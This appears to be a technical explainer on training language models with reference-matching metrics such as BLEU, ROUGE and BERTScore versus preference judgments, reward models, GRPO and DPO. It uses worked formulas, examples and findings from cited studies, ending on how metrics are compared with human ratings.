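# When Matching a Reference Answer Fails to Train Aligned Behavior

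## What are reference-matching metrics, and how can they train a model?

A reference-matching metric is a formula or model that scores a text by its similarity to a reference, an answer that someone has accepted as correct or good. A person or a stronger language model may have written the reference. Researchers in translation and summarization built these metrics to evaluate systems, but developers can also use them to train a language model by adjusting it so that its answers score higher. The main alternative is to train on preference judgments, in which a person or a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

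Both signals are proxies for aligned behavior, which is harder to measure. Aligned behavior means acting as users and developers intend, which includes being helpful, being honest and declining harmful requests. It differs from knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so it can correct them but should not make them in its own code. Similarly, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A training signal therefore has to distinguish the wanted behavior from everything else the model can produce.

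### Counting shared words

The simplest metrics count overlap. They work on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words (a unigram is one word, a bigram two). The best known is BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C_{\text{cand}}(g),\, C_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g C_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

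The sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the candidate, and $C$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in each text. The minimum in the numerator "clips" the count, so a repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. For example, if the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is "the" repeated six times, clipping lowers the unigram precision from 6/6 to 2/6.

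Precision alone favors short answers, because a few safe words may all match. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. In the form that Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give, the whole score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r\\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally equal, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the precisions, and $N$ is normally 4.

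With the same reference, five of the six words in the candidate "the cat is on the mat" match (all but "is"), so $p_1 = 5/6$. Three of its five bigrams match ("the cat", "on the" and "the mat"), so $p_2 = 3/5$. Both sentences have six words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU up to bigrams is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 3/5} = \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. For the shorter candidate "the cat sat", both precisions are 1, but the brevity penalty is $\exp(1 - 6/3)$, which lowers the score to about 0.37.

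Extending the comparison to four-word sequences causes a problem. Only one of the longer candidate's four trigrams matches, and none of its three 4-grams does, so the geometric mean is zero even though the sentences differ by a single word. This rarely matters when scoring a whole test set, because standard BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. But training requires a score for each answer. Implementations for single sentences therefore use smoothing, a small correction that keeps a 4-gram count of zero from making the whole score zero.

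Lin, in *ROUGE*, turned the ratio around for summaries in 2004. ROUGE-N is a recall measure: it divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, so it falls when a summary leaves material out. The variant that training papers often use is ROUGE-1 F1, which balances recall against precision on single words. If $m$ is the clipped number of matching words, then

$$R = \frac{m}{|\text{reference}|}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{|\text{candidate}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

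For the two six-word cat sentences, $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 5/6, or about 0.83. For "the cat sat", $P$ is 1, $R$ is 1/2 and $F_1$ is about 0.67. $F_1$ doesn't depend on word order, so a shuffled copy of the reference would score 1.

Another variant, ROUGE-L, does depend on order because it measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one bigram with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, even though the gunman does the killing in the second. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

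The two metrics handle multiple references differently. For each n-gram, BLEU uses the highest count in any one reference, so a candidate can match phrases from different references. Lin's procedure scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score.

A third overlap metric, chrF, computes an F-score over sequences of characters instead of words. It gives "kill" partial credit against "killed" for the letters they share, where a word-based metric would give none, so it suits languages in which word endings change a lot. Edit-distance metrics, such as TER, count the changes needed to turn the candidate into the reference.

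### Comparing embeddings and learning from ratings

Overlap metrics can give a low score to a sentence that means the same thing as the reference but uses different words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats the sequence "people like" and the second repeats only "cars".

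BERTScore replaces exact matching with a comparison of embeddings. A language model such as BERT turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. The metric then takes the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the candidate. Each reference token keeps its best match in the candidate, and the average of these is recall. Precision runs the other way. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the candidate. If the reference has $K$ tokens and the candidate has $L$, then

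$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

and an F-score combines the two as in ROUGE-1 F1. The matching is "greedy": several tokens may share the same partner. In the cat example "sat" finds no exact copy of itself in the candidate but still earns the similarity of its closest neighbor. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones. Raw scores tend to bunch in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaling. For each language they average BERTScore over a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences, and treat that average as the zero point. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read and leaves the ranking of systems alone.

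A learned metric is a neural network that developers have trained to output a quality score, usually using human ratings, whereas BERT itself was not trained on human ratings of translations. Well-known examples in translation are BLEURT, COMET and MetricX. Some learned metrics use the candidate and the reference, some also use the source sentence, and some judge the translation from the source alone, a task known as quality estimation. A learned metric that uses a reference still measures closeness to an approved answer, but people's ratings have shaped what counts as close.

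### The reference as a target

The most direct use of a reference in training involves no metric at all. In supervised fine-tuning the developer shows the model a prompt $x$ and a reference $y$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model assigns the reference a higher probability, token by token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta\big(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}\big)$$

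where $y_{<n}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $n$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. One difference is that developers mask the prompt, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions.

Suppose the model has reached "the cat" and the reference continues with "sat". If the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.2, that position adds $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.61, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers that to 0.69. The loss at that position doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between sensible continuations, such as "is", and nonsensical ones, such as "carburetor".

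*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) lists two drawbacks of this objective. First, the model always continues a correct prefix during training, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Second, the loss is defined on single words, while people care about the quality of the whole sentence.

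### Scoring the model's own answers

One remedy for both complaints is reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward. The model generates answers, the metric scores each complete answer against the reference, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

Minimum risk training is an early version. Statistical translation systems had used it for years before Shen and colleagues brought it to neural ones. Write $\Delta(y, y^{(s)})$ for the loss of a candidate $y$ measured against the reference $y^{(s)}$ for source sentence $x^{(s)}$. The "risk" is the average loss under the model's own probabilities:

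$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{s}\sum_{y} P_\theta\big(y \mid x^{(s)}\big)\,\Delta\big(y, y^{(s)}\big)$$

Shen and colleagues used the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU as their default loss; *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) uses 1 minus BLEU, which is equivalent for training. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, so the first is the best. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 lowers the risk to −0.71, and shifting them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83.

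BLEU has no useful derivative because it counts whole words and so does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, but the method does not need one. In the gradient of the risk, $\Delta$ appears only as a number that multiplies the gradient of each candidate's log-probability, so any scoring rule can supply it. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) relies on the same property to train translation models with other automatic metrics. Because summing over all possible translations is impossible, Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 from the model for each sentence, removed duplicates, added the reference, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 over that set. An exponent on the probabilities controls how sharply the rescaled distribution favors the most likely candidates.

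Recent work on language models more often uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers and a reward function gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

which is its distance from the group average in units of the group's standard deviation. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, a positive advantage marks an answer that scores above the group's mean and a negative one an answer below it, while the small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. It also clips the update, a device from the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), so that a single step cannot move the model very far. PPO normally trains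 a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it, because the group's average does that job.

Suppose four sampled answers have BLEU scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If all four scores were 0.2 higher, the advantages would be the same. In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with those of the other sampled answers, not on its absolute score. If all four tie, none of them produces an update.

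Chang and colleagues use BLEU as the reward, scoring each answer against one or more references for its prompt. They drew their training data from a pool of 50,000 prompts. People had written 45.2% of the references in that pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had produced the rest.

### Preference judgments and reward models

A preference judgment does not need a reference answer. Usually, a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning produces two answers to a prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. The labeler does not have to write a good answer or say how much better the chosen one is.

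To turn such choices into a score, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If $r(x, y)$ is the strength of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

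where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. An advantage of one point gives about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the strength of every answer would change nothing, and a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these strengths. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then fit it to a collection of judgments, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, by minimizing

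$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In the second case, the update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. Once trained, the network can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts for which nobody has expressed a preference.

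The reward model then takes the place that BLEU had in the previous setup. One arm of Chang and colleagues' experiment does just this, running GRPO with a reward model so that the comparison with BLEU changes the source of the reward and keeps the algorithm. Reinforcement learning on a reward model generally includes a restraint as well. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, the goal is to maximize

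$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model, from which training begins, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second. (Papers call the starting model the "reference model", an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with a reference answer.) The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate, and it also keeps the answers varied.

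### Turning a metric into preferences

A developer can also combine the two signals by using a reference to decide which of two answers is preferred, then training on the resulting pairs. The usual algorithm for this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the objective above. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes that objective has a known form,

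$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the troublesome part, because computing it would require a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the language model itself:

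$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Each update favors the chosen answer over the rejected one, and is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

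In the original DPO recipe, the starting model samples two answers per prompt and people label which is better. The DPO loss doesn't depend on who or what ranks the answers, so a metric can do the labeling when a reference is available. The developer samples several answers, scores each against the reference with BLEU or BERTScore, and makes the higher scorer $y_c$ and the lower one $y_r$. An LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to compare answers, can also do the labeling. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) focuses on judges that compare two outputs, partly because DPO can use their verdicts directly.

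Ranking two answers by score discards the size of the gap between them. A pair with BLEU scores of 0.31 and 0.30 produces the same label as a pair with 0.60 and 0.10, although the first gap may reflect only a single article or comma. GRPO would preserve the difference between those gaps if all four answers were in one group. A developer using DPO who wants to take gap size into account has to do so when building the pairs, for instance by discarding near-ties.

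## What does a reference tell a model that a preference does not, and the reverse?

A reference shows the model one complete answer, including its facts, order and format. A preference judgment only ranks two answers, and both may be bad. But a person who can't do the task well enough to write a reference may still recognize the better of two answers.

### How much information each signal carries

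A token carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information for a model that gives it probability $p$. A 200-token reference therefore carries 200 bits if the model gives each token a probability of one half. A preference between two answers carries at most 1 bit on average, and only about 0.47 bits if the model could already predict it 90% of the time.

Most of those 200 bits may have nothing to do with quality. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that nothing in a reference marks which of its features matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to learn incidental wording along with the substance. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, $k$ sampled answers supply at most $k$ useful bits per prompt, but all of those bits concern success. Over many samples, the features that matter correlate with the reward, while the others vary independently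 of it and average out. The same reasoning should apply to a large set of preference judgments.

Morris and colleagues tested the idea by limiting how many parameters training could change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning raised its score to 91% and supervised fine-tuning to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Reinforcement learning rewarded an exact match with the known final answer, so it also used a reference, but only the part that showed whether the solution was right. Most requests for advice have no final answer that a program can check.

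When a user cares about style, however, the details matter. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) adapted models to individual writers using fewer than ten demonstrations, or examples of each person's writing. In a direct comparison, demonstrations were about ten times as sample-efficient as pairwise preferences. A few emails show a person's greeting, tone and usual length, which would take many comparisons to convey.

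### The reference as a ceiling

With $m$ matching words, the formula for ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|\text{candidate}| + |\text{reference}|}$$

Since $m$ can't exceed the length of either text, the score can't exceed 1, and the reference itself scores 1. BLEU and BERTScore have the same property, because no n-gram precision and no cosine similarity can exceed 1. For any such score $s$ and a single reference $y^*$,

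$$s(y, y^*) \le s(y^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

So the score can't rank any answer above the reference, however good the answer is. (A learned metric need not obey this inequality exactly, since nothing in its design forces two identical texts to receive the top score.)

Suppose the reference is "do not take these two medicines together". A more helpful answer might be "do not take these two medicines together because they can cause bleeding". All seven reference words match, but the answer has 12 words, so adding the useful reason lowers its $F_1$ from 1 to 14/19, or about 0.74.

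The ceiling does no harm while all of the model's answers are worse than the reference, because training then only needs the score to rank the sampled answers correctly. The ceiling matters once the model can write answers better than the reference, which will happen sooner if the references come from hurried annotators or a weaker model.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit. Shaikh and colleagues note that it only trains a model to mimic demonstrations, whereas methods that compare demonstrations with the model's own output can in some circumstances surpass the demonstrator. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. In one test, the experimenters trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in their number of bold sections,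 and compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer alone. DPO increased the number of sections the model wrote even when both answers had fewer than it already produced. The number of bold sections is a crude stand-in for quality, but the test shows how a pair can teach a model which way to change, when the chosen answer alone would only teach it to match that answer.

### Which differences matter

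A similarity score also contains no account of which differences from the reference matter. Take the same reference and four possible answers:

| Answer | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not take these medicines together | 6 | 6 | 0.92 |
| do take these two medicines together | 6 | 6 | 0.92 |
| do not take these two medicines together because they can cause bleeding | 12 | 7 | 0.74 |
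| combining them is dangerous so avoid it | 7 | 0 | 0 |

For "do take these two medicines together", precision is 6/6 and recall is 6/7, which gives an $F_1$ of 12/13, or about 0.92. "Combining them is dangerous so avoid it" is correct advice but scores 0, because it shares no word with the reference. Any informed reader would rank the second answer higher. The first two rows show why the formula fails: leaving out "not" lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out "two", since each is one word in seven.

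Metrics that account for word order have the same problem. The dangerous answer also scores 0.92 under ROUGE-L, because its six words appear in the reference in the same order. Its BLEU score is 0.67, far above the safe paraphrase's zero. If these two were the only answers in a GRPO group scored by ROUGE-1 F1, the dangerous answer would have an advantage of +1 and the safe one −1, so training would make the dangerous answer more likely. A developer who used the score to label pairs for DPO would mark the dangerous answer as chosen.

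A preference judgment avoids the error because the rater reads both answers for their meaning, so the safe answer can use any valid wording, not just the reference's.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't score the model's answers. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) shows that its update has the same form as a reinforcement-learning update in which every token of the reference has an advantage of 1. In the medicine example, "not" and "two" therefore get equal credit, and the model never gets a low score for producing the dangerous sentence.

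Methods that score sampled answers can correct such mistakes if the score is right. This benefit comes from the sampling rather than from preferences themselves, since GRPO with BLEU as the reward also scores the model's own answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of fresh samples when training a model to shorten its reasoning. The model generated eight responses to each question, and training kept only the correct ones within 3,500 tokens. When the model kept generating new samples as it changed, its responses quickly became shorter and it stayed accurate. A second version used the same filter and objective but drew its samples in large batches, so much of the data came from an outdated version of the model. It shortened the responses only modestly and lost much of its accuracy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal,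 On-Policy Data* also reports better results from methods that sample from the current model and reduce the probability of some of its answers.

But pushing down the model's samples adds to supervised fine-tuning only if the method treats some samples differently from others. SPIN treats the reference as the preferred answer and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that a linear version of SPIN makes the same update, on average, as supervised fine-tuning. If training pushes down every sample equally, the effects cancel because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The method of Shaikh and colleagues treats samples differently by also ranking the model's later samples above its earlier ones, and it uses DPO's loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the writing of particular authors, its win rates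 with Mistral 7B averaged 11 percentage points above those of supervised fine-tuning.

A score can reinforce only what the model samples, so references have an advantage when the desired behavior is rare. Suppose a model warns about a certain drug interaction in one answer out of 1,000. A group of eight samples then has about a 0.8% chance of containing the warning, and the other groups contain no warning to reward. Training on a reference that contains the warning raises its probability directly. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) makes this point about behaviors that a model rarely produces by itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, adds that demonstrations extend what a model can do when they contain steps it would not reliably produce, but if they mainly display a style or format it can already produce, they only change what it tends to do.

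### The original case for comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons because people can recognize some behaviors that they can't demonstrate. For example, few people could specify how a simulated one-legged robot's joints should move at each moment of a backflip, but anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while the robot learned to maximize the reward model's output. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

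The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves. On standard benchmark tasks, they mostly used contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task. The contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 judgments, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the program never learned to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

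A score would contain more information than a choice if people made both with equal care and accuracy, but people are less reliable when they score. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports a similar result from earlier experiments in which some people scored items and others compared them directly. The order derived from the scores typically contained more errors than the direct comparisons did.

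### Does preference training add information or make the search easier?

A separate reward model appears unnecessary. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source, so a reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the judgments it was trained on, and no person has judged the new samples it ranks. DPO, which needs no separate reward model, should therefore do at least as well. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same model under idealized conditions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions.

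Their experiments came out differently. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using DPO throughout so that only the data differed. "Offline" training used the original preference pairs. In "online" training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model fitted to the same original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o, as the judge, favored the online models. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that online training wins because it uses more samples.

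Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between generating and verifying. Recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn the simpler skill from a limited number of judgments. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward. On this account, preference training makes better use of the information in the judgments without adding any, so its advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

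They then looked for cases where verifying an answer is no easier than writing one. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training gained at most about one percentage point. In another, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L scores against a human-written summary, and online training gained nothing. To predict ROUGE-L from the prompt and the answer alone, a reward model would in effect have to learn the hidden reference, and a language model that had learned it could write it out. Defining quality as closeness to one text therefore removed the benefit of easy verification. This result doesn't apply to training that computes the metric directly, as in the GRPO experiments of Chang and colleagues, because the formula takes the reference as an input and no network has to learn it.

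Theoretical work offers some further support. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarizes a theorem of Setlur and colleagues. When experts solve the same problem in varied ways, the shortfall of a model that imitates $n$ of their solutions shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{1/n}$, whereas with a verifier it shrinks as $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the shortfall would fall by a factor of 10 at best under imitation and by a factor of 100 with a verifier. *DDO-RM* (2026) cites a similar result from Shi and colleagues, but notes that it holds when the reward is easier to estimate than the best language model, and doesn't show that a separate reward model is always better.

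A model trained with DPO can itself serve as a reward model, with the log-ratio in the DPO loss as its score, but it usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute one explanation for this, that the model also has to learn to generate good answers. They prove that accurate ranking does not require good generation. For such a model to score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability it gives to correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta$ equal to $\beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that almost never generated correct answers at the start could learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never generate a correct one.

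Razin and colleagues tested whether a DPO-style model must be able to generate correct answers in order to recognize them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The DPO-style model told correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it couldn't generate a single correct route. The researchers instead attribute the usual gap between the two kinds of model to wording. The DPO-style score depends more on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising it for one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Separate reward models coped better with paraphrased and translated answers, but had no clear advantage when the subject changed to math or code.

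This weakens one step in Swamy and colleagues' account, their explanation of why separate reward models rank better, but it doesn't remove the gain they measured from online training. A developer also can't assume that a model will judge answers better than it writes them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to evaluate its own answers, with limited success, and using it as the reward model brought no improvement. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes the relation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as still intensely debated.

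### What a preference leaves out

A preference doesn't record the size of a difference, so the model that wins more comparisons isn't always the better one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each, so it wins two of the three comparisons despite a much smaller total improvement.

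The impossibility proof needs only two prompts. Two developers can agree that model A is better on the first and model B is better on the second, but weigh the prompts differently, so that one wants model A and the other wants model B. Their preference data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data gives both developers the same model, and one developer gets the wrong model. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer, but nearly everyone would choose the better answer whether the flaw in the other was a spelling mistake or harmful medical advice.

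Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The labelers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing an answer. A simplified test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training with the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In full training, the two methods favored the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the figures were 56.7% and 52.8% when each case was weighted by its stated value. DPO did better on differences of style. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are only a rough measure of what people value.

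Similarity scores do put a number on how much better one answer is than another, but that number may be wrong. In the medicine example, the dangerous answer scores 0.92 and the other scores 0.

More preference data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a quick method scores 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, while a careful method scores 0.9 on each. The quick method wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one has the higher total, 2.7 against 2. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove more generally that even unlimited, error-free preferences can lead to a model far worse than the best one available. The possible loss grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from. As a possible remedy, they cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of actual scores to the preferences limits the loss to a constant factor.

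A preference also omits the rater's reasons. If the chosen answer is more accurate, shorter and politer, training on the label rewards all three features. Many comparisons can separate these features, but not when raters have a consistent bias, such as a liking for length or flattery. Zhao and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.0 Pro as a simulated rater to compare two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions. One answer in each pair included steps that rechecked or revised earlier ones. In a substantial majority of cases, the model chose the other, more direct answer. That choice is reasonable when both answers are right, but training on such labels would also discourage rechecking on harder problems, where it prevents errors.

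Finally, raters can't judge what they can't see or check. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard reward for their simulated robots because torques aren't visible in a video clip. Raters may also lack the facts they need. An informed reader can easily rank the two medicine answers, but a rater who doesn't know whether the medicines interact can only guess or look it up. A reference written by a pharmacist would supply that fact.

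Preferences are therefore also limited by the judge's ability. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case in which a system samples $N$ answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, the expected gain is $\rho$ times the gain from a perfect judge. In a simulation with 4,096 answers and a correlation of 0.5, using the imperfect judge produced 50.2% of the gain from a perfect one.

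## How closely do reference-based scores follow human judgment?

The medicine example shows that a similarity score can rank a worse answer above a better one, but not how often this happens. Researchers study this through meta-evaluation, in which they collect human ratings of a set of outputs, score the same outputs with a metric, and measure how well the two agree. Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests metrics every year.

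### Collecting the ratings

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of rating a translation. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks the errors and then uses a slider to give a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks the errors and gives each one a category and a severity, which determine the score. A minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

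Human raters often disagree with one another. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a gold standard. The average annotator agreed with this gold standard on only 54.7% of pairs of translations of the same text, even though it was derived from the annotators' own scores. A metric that agrees with one rater 60% of the time may therefore do about as well as another rater would.

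### Comparing whole systems

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, set out the comparison formally. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the human score of system $i$'s output on input $j$, and $F_{ij}$ for the metric's score of the same output. At the system level, researchers average both over the $L$ inputs that people have rated:

$$\bar{Y}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} Y_{ij}, \qquad \bar{F}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} F_{ij}$$

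Every system now has one human average and one metric average. For years, researchers usually used Pearson's correlation to measure how well the two agree, meaning how closely the two sets of averages follow a straight line. One very bad system can distort it. Suppose four good systems have human averages of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and metric averages of 32, 31, 30 and 29. The metric ranks them exactly backwards, and the correlation is −1. If a fifth system has a human average of 20 and a metric average of 5, the correlation over all five is about 0.99. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that such outliers had made metrics look more reliable in WMT's results than they were.

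Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. In the example, the metric correctly orders the four pairs that include the bad system but gets the other six wrong, so its accuracy is 40%.

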